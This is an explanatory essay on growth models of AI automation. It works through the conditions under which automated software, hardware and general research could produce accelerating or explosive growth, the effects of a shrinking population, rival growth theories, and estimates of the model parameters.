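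The error in the proof is to treat AI's fraction of total research capacity, M/(L + M), as if it determined AI's contribution in the same way for every σ. The critical value of AI's input share, s*, is 94% for every σ, but the number of machines needed to reach it depends on σ. If σ = 2, and people and machines are equally productive when equally numerous, AI's input share reaches 94% only when AI supplies 99.6% of capacity. The preprint's conclusion is therefore right for its own parameters, but it would be wrong if s* were below one half. For example, AI would need to supply only 31% of capacity to reach a critical input share of 40%.

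If people and machines are complements, AI's input share falls as machines accumulate. An economy could therefore start above the critical share and drop below it by buying more AI capital. The acceleration would then end unless machines kept taking over new tasks.

The preprint also considers the case where electricity limits computing. If energy supply grows 3% a year and chips have reached the physical limit of efficiency, AI capital can grow no faster than energy, even if output could pay for more. The explosion stops, and with λ = φ = 0.5 and b = 0.08, technology growth settles at 3.2% a year. In the running example, the same limit would allow 1.0% growth, but investment alone can't sustain that much, so the economy would run short of money for AI capital before it ran short of energy.

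## Letting research improve the AI capital

If AI capital is funded from output but doesn't get cheaper or better, it grows only 2.2% a year in the running example, even if machines do all the research. For it to grow 20% a year, each unit of spending has to buy more research work every year, which takes better software and chips, and both come from research. If machines do part of that research, AI capital helps improve itself, and m becomes a result of the model instead of an assumption.

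### Software research on a fixed stock of chips

In the simplest case, AI systems do all software research by themselves on a fixed number of chips, C. Q is again the amount of research that each chip performs with current software, so research input is C × Q. The idea production function then describes how fast Q improves:

dQ/dt = δ × (C × Q)^λ × Q^φ

Dividing by Q gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

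g = δ × C^λ × Q^(λ − (1 − φ))

Better software enlarges the artificial workforce, which adds λ to the exponent. It also makes the next percentage gain harder to find, which subtracts 1 − φ. Growth accelerates if λ is the larger of the two, or in other words if the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), exceed 1. At r = 1 growth is constant, and below 1 it slows. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent λ + φ instead. His r and this one cross 1 at the same point but differ everywhere else.)

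If λ = 1 and r = 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If r = 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 19% more time.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

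With r = 1.25, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years, so growth is explosive. With the running example's r of 0.32, each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last, and the third takes 18 years. Software research appears to have much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole, which is why this loop gets so much attention.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that full automation is not enough to cause one if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes a feedback loop that did accelerate for a long time, in which larger human populations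 produced more food and more ideas about how to produce it. From the year 0 to 2000, successive doublings of the world's population took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

#### The jump at the start

Research input would jump when machines take over research, but this jump is separate from acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

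If r is below 1, progress jumps and then slows down, but the slowdown can take a very long time. Suppose automation multiplies research input by 100. Progress returns to its original pace once software has improved by a factor of 100^(r/(1 − r)). With r = 0.32, this factor is about 9. With r = 0.8, it is 100 million, and software would probably reach a physical limit first. So an r slightly below 1 rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense but still allows a great deal of fast progress.

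#### Before automation is complete

While people still do part of the research, only a fraction s of any improvement in AI feeds back into research input. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, the condition for acceleration becomes r × s > 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a version with one more factor, because more efficient software may not translate one for one into more capable AI:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

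Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on an index that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI has not reached the threshold but could do so soon, because the gain has been rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of the co-authors describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft.

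### Adding hardware and the wider economy

Davidson and colleagues extend the loop to four activities: software research, hardware research, general research that raises productivity elsewhere, and the production of goods and services. The stock of hardware, C, now consists of an amount of investment in chips, Z, and the computing power that each dollar of it buys, H. AI capital is therefore

M = Z × H × Q.

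Software research raises Q, hardware research raises H, and economic output pays for Z. In the technological feedback loop, better software and chips supply more AI labour, which does more software and hardware research. In the economic feedback loop, AI labour raises output, which pays for more chips.

To trace each loop once, suppose machines do 10% of the tasks in all four activities and AI capital rises by 1%. Tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so research input rises by 0.1% in every field.

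The returns to research are about 1 in software and 5 in hardware. A 0.1% increase in research therefore eventually improves software by 0.1% and hardware by 0.5%, so the same investment in chips supplies 0.6% more AI capital, completing one turn of the technological loop.

In the economic loop, output rises by 0.1% directly, because machines do a tenth of the work that people used to do. General research has returns of 0.53 and adds another 0.05%. The economy can then afford about 0.15% more chips.

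Through the two loops, the original 1% produces a further 0.75%. The next round adds 0.57%, and the total eventually reaches about 4%. If the first round had produced more than 1%, each later round would have been larger than the one before.

#### The explosion condition

Growth is explosive if the returns in the four activities, each multiplied by the share of its tasks that machines do, add up to more than 1:

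b_S × r_S + b_H × r_H + b_G × r_G + b_Y × r_Y > 1

The subscripts stand for software, hardware, general research and output. Output has returns of 1 because 1% more output pays for 1% more chips. With the values of Davidson and colleagues, the condition is

b_S + 5 × b_H + 0.53 × b_G + b_Y > 1.

The 0.53 is the running example's 0.32 divided by labour's share in production, 0.6. It describes technology that multiplies only labour, and it already accounts for the extra buildings and machines that a richer economy accumulates. Without the software and hardware terms, the formula reduces to the earlier condition, r × s > 1 − α, with a smaller labour share because machines do some of the work.

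If machines do the same share of tasks in several activities and none in the others, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the returns.

| Activities with automated tasks | Sum of returns | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1 = 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 1 + 5 = 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Everything except hardware research | 1 + 0.53 + 1 = 2.53 | 40% |
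| General research and production | 0.53 + 1 = 1.53 | 65% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% only reaches the boundary |
| General research | 0.53 | no share is enough |

Hardware matters most because research effort has improved it more. A 1% improvement in either chips or software raises AI capital by the same amount, but a given percentage increase in research effort has improved chips about five times as much as software. Automating a fifth of hardware research therefore has the same effect in this formula as automating all software research.

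#### Software on the boundary

Fully automated software research has a sum of exactly 1, so by itself it makes progress neither accelerate nor fade. The growth rate at r = 1 is δ × C^λ, however, so it rises whenever the number of chips rises, even if AI did not cause the increase. Automating a small share of other work also makes progress accelerate. If machines do all software research and 5% of everything else, the sum is 1.33, and Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches infinite output within six years.

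It is equally easy to fall on the other side of the boundary. Machines would also have to do 3% of the tasks in the other activities if software's returns were 0.8, and 8% if they were 0.5.

#### Growth below the threshold

Below the threshold, the same equations determine m. The next table shows their results for the running example, with human labour growing 1% a year in every activity.

| Share of tasks automated in all four activities | Long-run growth of AI capital | Long-run technology growth |
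|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | 0.32% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.49% |
| 8.7% | 20% | 0.86% |
| 10% | 27% | 1.2% |
| 12% | 69% | 2.9% |
| 13% | 310% | 13% |
| 13.3% or more | explosive | explosive |

In this model, the economy sustains the running example's 20% rate when machines do 8.7% of all tasks. If automation stopped there, growth would stay constant. But treating m as fixed becomes a bad approximation as automation continues, because automating another 3.3% of all tasks more than triples the growth rate of AI capital.

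#### Forethought's three loops

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also adds up the returns of separate loops for software, chip technology and chip production. It assumes that AI has already taken over the cognitive work. In chip production, robots build the factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, which gives returns of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises the returns above 1.

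| Loops included | Forethought's probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip technology | 65% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

These probabilities are judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The combined figures are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because all three loops would be weak if, for example, greater intelligence helped little with research.

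### Objections to the thresholds

#### Research also needs experiments

The fixed stock of chips has to run experiments as well as artificial researchers. Experiments already use most of the computing at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments and other training runs for unreleased models used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Whether this prevents a software explosion depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose research combines thinking and experiments in Cobb-Douglas form, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more useful experiments, both inputs grow with Q, and an explosion still requires r > 1. If useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, their number stays constant and only thinking grows with Q. An explosion then requires 0.6 × r > 1, so r must exceed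 1.67. If thinking and experiments are complements, as Whitfill and Wu found when they counted only experiments near full size, a fixed number of experiments limits how much research can grow, and no value of r produces an explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep speeding them up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adds that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, though it considers the evidence mixed. Hardware research and economic growth would also provide more chips for experiments, but building chip factories takes years. The objection therefore applies mainly to the software loop on its own.

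#### The software value comes from other fields

Estimates of r for software draw on fields such as computer chess (0.8) and linear programming (1.1), which may be weak evidence about the AI models that would do the research. Past progress in algorithms also relied on fast growth in computing. Attributing all of this progress to researchers makes an estimate of r too high for a world where the number of chips is fixed.

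More recent estimates of r for AI research itself, based on limited data, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Forethought argues that r could be higher, because efficiency measures track only the resources software needs for familiar work and leave out the new abilities that research also produces.

This dispute has little effect on the 13% threshold, which rises to 14% if software's returns are 0.5 and falls to 12% if they are 2. Hardware's returns matter more, since halving them to 2.5 raises the threshold to 20%. Forethought estimates returns of about 4 for chip technology, after allowing for the non-labour inputs to chip research, the greater capability of models trained on better chips, and the easiest improvements getting used up. This gives a threshold of 15%. Forethought would lower its estimate somewhat further because current chip designs may be approaching fundamental limits, but it expects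 the value to stay comfortably above 1. Without hardware improvements, however, the result depends on software's returns alone, and estimates of those fall on both sides of 1.

#### Bottlenecks

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain how an explosion could occur at 13% automation, even though people would still be doing 87% of the work. It could occur because their model uses a Cobb-Douglas form, in which more work on automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of work on the others.

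When the inputs are complements, the 13% has to be AI's input share, s, which is much smaller than the share of tasks that machines do. If σ = 0.5 and there is one unit of AI capital per person, machines have to do 28% of the tasks in every activity for s to reach 13%. With 45 units per person, they have to do 72%, and the required share keeps rising as AI capital accumulates. Davidson and colleagues reply that machines can take over tasks fast enough to offset this, which would meet the condition on automation speed.

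Bottlenecks can also arise within software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model that uses computing for two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computing, even eliminating the computing needed for one only doubles overall efficiency. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance can improve by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which acceleration is real but temporary.

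### Cheaper work and new kinds of work

The one-sector model leaves out AI becoming able to do new tasks, so Tadepalli derives separate conditions for efficiency (doing known tasks more cheaply) and capability (doing new ones). If an AI system can write code at a thousandth of today's cost but can't choose which experiments to run, people still have to choose them.

In his model, the stock of chips and the number of researchers are both fixed. Improvements in AI technology, A, have two effects:

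- The work that each chip does on automated tasks grows as A^η.
- The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ).

The supply of machine labour therefore grows as A^η. The ceiling that people put on research is L/(1 − b)^(1/(1 − σ)), so it grows as A^(μ/(1 − σ)). In the long run, research input follows the slower of the two. An explosion requires research input to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas, so both of these conditions have to hold:

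λ × η/(1 − φ) > 1 and λ × μ/[(1 − σ) × (1 − φ)] > 1

The left-hand condition is about efficiency, and the right-hand one is about capability. If η = 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r > 1. The capability condition is new and replaces the assumption that AI has already automated all research. In this model people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can happen if their share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

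Both conditions must hold, even if one is exceeded by a wide margin. Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 and capability returns of 3.45. At those values, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. The same doubling raises the human ceiling about elevenfold. A simulation that varies the inputs shows that both estimates are very uncertain.

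| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Simulated cases above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only what earlier researchers have published. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

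Software thus remains near the boundary of an explosion in a more detailed model. In the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion, however fast AI learned new tasks. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments, and including them would make an explosion harder. It leaves out full automation and treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. Changing either of these assumptions could make an explosion easier.

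New tasks also matter for the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output. AI progress might accelerate on tasks with quick, clear measures of success, such as making an algorithm faster, but remain slow on other tasks. Software could then improve explosively while b_Y and b_G stayed small, and economic growth would change much less than AI research.

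### How long each round takes

In the equations so far, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, a developer has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Training runs alone can take leading companies three months or more.

In the example with r = 1.25, continuous feedback produces infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. If each generation instead takes three months and its gains arrive all at once, software is about 5,000 times as efficient at that date. Growth is still accelerating then, but efficiency remains finite at every date.

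A quantity can become infinite in finite time only if successive generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If AI takes over the work of doubling computing speed and thinks twice as fast after each doubling, the doublings might take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, and all of them would be complete after four years. But if the doublings took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and they would never all be complete.

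Chips take time to manufacture and models take time to train, so Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some minimum. He concludes that growth which accelerates without reaching infinity (a Type I explosion) is the normal case. The conditions above still show whether feedback is strong enough to accelerate growth, but output becomes infinite at a finite date only if feedback is instant.

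Ord considers it plausible that AI progress first grows at a steady rate set by human researchers, then accelerates as machines take over and generations get shorter. In this scenario, growth settles at a much higher steady rate once generations are as short as they can be, and finally slows as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might come from the available data or the type of chip, and lie well below any ultimate limit on intelligence.

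Measuring returns partway through this process could not show how it will end. Returns above 1 over some range are evidence for an explosion, but they could fall later, and returns below 1 could rise. Ord also points out that even a constant speed-up matters, since if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

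## Working out growth when the population stops growing

In the running example, the number of human researchers grows 1% a year. When output pays for AI capital, or research improves it, every long-run growth rate is a multiple of that rate unless growth explodes. If the population is constant, those long-run growth rates are therefore zero. Technology can still rise for a very long time, and how high it rises depends on whether the population levels off or shrinks.

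### Research by people alone

Setting n = 0 in the equation for the growth rate of g leaves dg/dt = −(1 − φ) × g², which has the solution

g(t) = g(0)/[1 + (1 − φ) × g(0) × t].

Suppose technology is growing 1% a year when the number of researchers stops rising. Growth falls to 0.5% a year after 32 years and to 0.25% after another 65. Technology reaches 1.6 times its starting level after 100 years and 3.1 times after 1,000. It has no upper limit, but it follows what economists call power-law growth, rising roughly as a power of time instead of exponentially.

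If n is below zero, the formula λn/(1 − φ) gives a negative growth rate. But technology cannot decline in this model, because researchers only add ideas and nobody forgets any. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, works out what happens instead. If the number of researchers falls at rate η, technology approaches a ceiling:

A* = A(0) × [1 + (1 − φ) × g(0)/(λη)]^(1/(1 − φ))

The ceiling exists because a shrinking population does only a finite amount of research. With λ = 1, a population that falls 1% a year will only ever do as much research as today's population would do in 100 years. In the running example, technology therefore never exceeds 1.6 times its starting level. If the population falls 0.5% a year, it does 200 years' worth of research, and the ceiling is 1.9 times the starting level.

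Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which "living standards stagnate for a population that vanishes". With his parameters, income per person levels off 60–90% above today's level if the population falls 1% a year. Growth also stops in fully endogenous models (φ = 1), because their growth rate falls along with the number of researchers, and income levels off at 2.7 times today's level.

Jones reports that technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the semi-endogenous ceiling when the population declines by 1% a year. However, his formula gives those figures for a decline of 0.5% a year, and gives 49 to 73 years for a decline of 1%.

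A shrinking population could in principle become richer because each person would have more of the existing buildings and machines. Jones points out that this raises capital per person forever only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out. Populations decline by perhaps 1% a year at most, while capital depreciates by 3–5% or more. If societies forgot knowledge at a constant rate, living standards would fall.

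#### When families choose how many children to have

Jones also lets parents choose how many children to have. They value their children but ignore the ideas those children might contribute to everyone else, so they have fewer than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies, and if it acts early enough, population and income both grow forever.

If society waits too long to adopt the best policy, even that policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then the stock of knowledge is so large relative to the population that an additional child's ideas are worth little. In Jones's calibration, where the population falls 0.5% a year without intervention, it is too late once technology growth drops below about 0.1%. In the running example, growth would take about 165 years to fall that far from 1%. Jones stresses that none of this is a forecast, and names AI as one way growth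 could continue despite a declining population.

### AI capital with its own growth rate

If AI capital grows at a fixed rate m and research is Cobb-Douglas, research input grows at

g_E = s × m − (1 − s) × η.

Long-run growth continues only if s × m exceeds (1 − s) × η, so m, the growth rate of AI capital, must exceed η × (1 − s)/s.

| AI's input share, s | Minimum m if population falls 0.5% a year | Minimum m if population falls 1% a year |
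|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 19% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 20% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the running example, AI capital grows 20% a year, which is above all of these. With s = 0.1 and a population falling 0.5% a year, research input grows 1.55% a year and technology 0.5%. Even if the population falls 1% a year, technology grows 0.35% a year, slightly faster than the 0.32% it would grow with people alone and a population rising 1% a year.

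Even if AI capital grows too slowly to keep research input from shrinking, it raises the level that technology eventually reaches. If AI capital grows at m = 3% a year, its share in research is s = 0.1, and the number of human researchers falls by 0.5% a year, research input shrinks by 0.15% a year. Technology levels off at 2.7 times its starting level, compared with 1.9 times when people do all the research.

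If the production function is not Cobb-Douglas, the condition holds only while s is constant. If people and machines are substitutes, the shrinking population eventually stops mattering. If they are complements and automation has stopped, research input eventually falls as fast as the population.

Continuing automation can prevent that. The human ceiling on research grows at x/(1 − σ) − η, so for that ceiling to rise, machines have to take over more than (1 − σ) × η of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ = 0.5 and a decline of 0.5%, the threshold is 0.25% a year, and at that rate the list of human tasks would take 277 years to halve. Slow automation is therefore enough, provided it never stops and AI capital stays plentiful.

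Zou (2025), in *Semi-Endogenous Growth with Automation and A.I*, also derives a sustainability condition for an economy under what he calls "demographic headwinds". In his model, AI does a fraction of research tasks, and an identity links the long-run growth of ideas to the growth of machine and human research capacity. Zou considers two assumptions about where the growth of machine capacity comes from. Under one, "exogenous A.I. drift", machine capacity has its own growth rate, as in the condition above.

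With "ideas-riding A.I.", machine capacity depends on the stock of ideas. If the two grow at the same rate (m = g), research input grows at s × g − (1 − s) × η. Technology can then grow at a steady positive rate only if r × s exceeds 1. In the running example r is 0.32, so growth fades.

Zou finds that long-run growth is the same whether households or a social planner make the choices, because the share of people in research has only a level effect. In Jones's model, a planner can change long-run growth because the planner also influences the number of children.

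### When output has to pay for the machines

A fixed m assumes that somebody keeps buying AI capital at the same pace while the economy slows. If the price of AI capital and the share of output spent on it are constant, technology growth follows

dg/dt = −λ × η × g − D × g², with D = 1 − φ − λ × s/(1 − α).

D measures how strongly the growing difficulty of ideas outweighs the feedback from output. In the running example, it is 3.1 if people do all the research and 1.43 if machines do. With a constant population, the first term is zero, and the equation is the same as for people alone, with D in place of 1 − φ. Growth again follows a power law and declines more slowly than with people alone, but the feedback from output is too weak to sustain it without a growing workforce.

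The table shows technology as a multiple of its starting level, when growth starts at 1% a year.

| Population | People do all research | s = 0.5 | Machines do all research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, after 100 years | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Constant, after 1,000 years | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Falling 0.5% a year, ceiling | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Falling 1% a year, ceiling | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the last column, a shrinking population can still reduce research even though the economy has no human researchers, because people produce the goods that pay for the machines. When the workforce shrinks 0.5% a year, output rises only while technology grows faster than 0.3% a year. Below that rate, total output declines even though income per person stays high, so firms buy less AI capital each year and research shrinks along with the workforce.

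Growth can continue if the price of AI capital keeps falling by more than η/s a year, which is 0.5% with fully automated research and 5% with s = 0.1. Both rates are modest by the standards of computing. But in the model by Davidson and colleagues, research produces the price declines, and all long-run growth rates below the explosion threshold are proportional to the growth rate of human labour. The 20% growth in AI capital sustained in their model with 8.7% of tasks automated would therefore fade to zero if the population stopped growing.

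Automating production as well changes this. Some evidence suggests that automation already compensates for ageing workforces. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with ageing populations have not grown more slowly since the 1990s, which they attribute to faster automation in those countries. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, within individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so productivity in a task grows faster once machines take it over.

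If automation goes far enough, D becomes negative, which is the condition for explosive growth. Growth then explodes from any positive starting rate if the population is constant, but only if technology is already growing fast enough when the population is shrinking. Suppose machines do all the research, labour's share in production is 0.3 and the population falls 0.5% a year. Technology growth explodes if it starts above about 2.1% and dies away if it starts below that. With a labour share of 0.2, a starting rate of 0.3% is enough for an explosion.

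### Does AI remove the need for people?

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* that AI probably does not sustain growth once the population stops growing. In their central model, AI knowledge makes researchers in other fields more productive, and general technology makes AI researchers more productive. They take their measure of how hard general ideas are to find from the American economy (1 − φ = 3.1), and the same measure for AI ideas from semiconductors (0.4). When the number of researchers grows 1% a year, general technology grows 1.6% and AI knowledge 5.2%.

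For a population that shrinks 1% a year, the paper reports growth rates of −1.6% and −5.2% for the two kinds of knowledge. Its own equations rule out negative growth, since research in them can only add to knowledge. Both growth rates instead approach zero, and both kinds of knowledge level off. The qualitative conclusion still holds. One trip around the loop between AI and general technology returns 52% of the original gain, so the loop cannot sustain itself.

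Almeida and colleagues find that AI could make up for a shrinking population only by making ideas easier to find. In one scenario, each AI discovery helps researchers so much that percentage gains become easier over time (φ above 1 for AI research). Growth can then explode while the population falls, but only if growth is fast enough at the start.

Much of their conclusion follows from how AI enters the model. AI knowledge multiplies the work of human researchers, so research stops without people, however many machines there are. Writing in January 2024, they set aside AI that could replace people in general as science fiction. Their result therefore applies to AI as a research tool and has little bearing on AI capital that does research by itself.

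AI might also affect the population. In separate work, Almeida and Sequeira show that automation can discourage families from having children if it makes labour-intensive work such as childcare much more expensive relative to other things.

### A rival theory in which growth continues

Everything so far assumes that ideas get harder to find. The main alternative among growth economists is second-wave endogenous growth theory, in which a larger population's researchers spread out over more products, so growth does not speed up. Young built the first such model in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998). In that model, when innovation becomes more profitable, the variety of solutions to similar problems increases.

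In these models, a constant number of researchers per product improves each product at a constant percentage rate. Population growth also raises income by increasing the variety of products, which people value. If the population stops growing, variety stops increasing but products keep improving, and income per person grows exponentially forever. If the population shrinks, the result depends on whether firms drop products as fast as the number of researchers falls. If firms keep the same range of products, research per product falls and growth fades, as in Jones's case with φ = 1.

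Philip Trammell points out in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that, in nearly all these models, an economy that shrank its range of products quickly enough could produce unlimited output in almost no time. Researchers who concentrated on fewer products would improve each of them faster, and the standard assumptions let larger quantities of the remaining goods make up for the lost variety. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that permanently returning to the variety of the early modern period would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in income. It is hard to believe that every country and company has overlooked such an opportunity.

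Young's model avoids this implication because extra researchers on the same product achieve very little. Trammell draws two alternative predictions for automated research:

- If Young is right, there may be a maximum rate at which anyone can improve a given product, however many artificial researchers work on it. With production automated too, growth could still accelerate without limit as robots built more robots, but it would not become infinite in finite time.
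- If the other models are right, the economy has been wasting most of its research. Artificial researchers that coordinated on a narrow range of products could then cause explosive growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

#### Evidence that could separate the theories

Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the question by studying individual technologies. To keep the density of computer chips growing 35% a year, Jones reports, the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold after the early 1970s. This contradicts the simplest second-wave models, in which constant effort per product sustains constant growth. But Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which every firm eventually runs out of improvements and exits, and new firms arrive with new technologies. Ideas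 get harder to find within each firm, yet the economy grows at a constant rate.

Estimates of φ from other data also disagree. Almeida and colleagues report that Ang and Madsen estimated 0.98 using data from 26 countries between 1870 and 2010, and that Klüppel and Knott found values between 1.02 and 1.24. These are all far above Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.1.

A sharper test would hold research effort on one technology constant. If chips follow the semi-endogenous equation with Jones's estimate of 1 − φ = 0.2 and λ = 1, the rate of progress would halve in about 14 years. In Young's model it would barely slow, because the additional researchers were contributing little. A sudden increase in effort would also help distinguish the models. If AI multiplied the research effort on one product by ten, progress on it would at first be ten times as fast in the semi-endogenous model but hardly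 faster in Young's. Economists would also need to check whether the number of products keeps pace with population.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls Young's strongly diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that growing variety is not the main reason larger populations have not sped up growth. Trammell likewise attributes most of the decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, but he gives the second-wave theory some weight because many growth economists accept it.

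## Choosing values for the parameters

The growth formulas have five parameters: n, m, r, s and σ. Economists have estimated all of them from past data, some parameters far better than others. Even a good estimate of past growth can be a bad choice for the long-run formulas, which assume that the growth rate continues forever.

### Growth in human researchers (n)

In the long run, n is the rate of population growth. The United Nations' 2024 projections show the world's population rising from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly. Growth averages 0.4% a year up to the peak and is a little below zero after it, so the running example's 1% is high. These projections depend heavily on guesses about future birth rates.

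The number of researchers has grown much faster than the population, though how much faster depends on who counts as a researcher. American research employment grew 2.1% a year between 1968 and 2019, according to *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023). Bloom and colleagues used research spending instead of headcounts, and their series grew 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

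Jones assumes that the labour force grows 1% a year and infers that the share of workers doing research has risen another 2% a year. The 2% is temporary, but it could continue for a long time, since a sevenfold rise in the research share takes 97 years at that pace. A forecast for 2050 can therefore reasonably use the combined 3% for the growth of human research, but the long-run formula should include only population growth.

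Headcounts from a young field are the least suitable for estimating long-run growth. Total staff at the leading AI companies has recently doubled or tripled every year. If a workforce of 10,000 kept doubling every year, it would exceed the world's total number of full-time researchers within ten years.

### Growth in AI capital (m)

Cunningham and colleagues collect recent estimates of the two components of AI capital, hardware and software efficiency, and of the trends behind them. The continuous rates below are the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples.

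| What is growing | Multiple per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips | 3.3 | 119% |
| Software efficiency, initial training only | 3 | 110% |
| Software efficiency, all stages of development | 3.5 to 10 | 125–230% |
| Computing used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 | 139–161% |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 | 110% |

The hardware and software figures together imply that AI capital is growing by 230% to 350% a year, more than ten times the running example's 20%. The hardware figure is more certain. Estimates of software efficiency differ by a factor of three because researchers can't observe it directly. They measure how much AI models have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from extra computing, and attribute the rest to software. Companies have also published little about the computing used for models released since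 2024.

These software estimates also describe the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, whereas AI capital depends on how much research a chip does when it runs the finished model. Training efficiency is a good proxy for this only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training computing, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) note in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and nobody has shown that it does.

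#### Which trends could last

Hardware growth comes from both better chips and more spending on them. If the 35% a year that Jones reports for chip density roughly matches how fast computing gets cheaper, the remaining 84 percentage points of hardware growth come from higher spending. At that pace, with output growing 3% a year, spending on AI chips would rise from 1% of economic output to all of it in less than six years.

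Obstacles could appear well before then. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies also pay for much of their expansion with money from investors, who could decide to stop providing it.

Chip improvement is the most durable of these trends. It has continued steadily for about four decades, but it depended on an 18-fold rise in the industry's research effort, or about 7% a year. If the effort had grown only 1% a year, the same relationship implies that chips would have kept improving by about 5% a year.

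Software progress has a shorter record, and it may depend on the growth of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a standard measure fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that software progress in initial training was 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements seem to help only with enough computing. In the extreme case, software progress would stop when computing stopped growing. Alternatively, researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more computing every year, in which case they could look for other methods if computing stopped growing.

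Companies can also move existing chips into research, just as a society can move more people into it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If this computing is counted as AI capital in research, that is a growth rate of more than 900% a year, but growth of this kind has to stop as the share approaches 100%.

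Current data support a very high m for a few years but not for a century. For the long run, 7.5% is a reasonable low value because the model by Davidson and colleagues gives that rate without any automation. A high value of 40% would require chips to keep improving at their historical rate of 35%, with another 5% from software and economic growth. The running example uses 20%, which is between the two.

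### Returns to research (r)

#### The whole economy

The standard estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared the growth of American productivity with the number of researchers behind it. They estimated that number by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives how many researchers the money could have hired.

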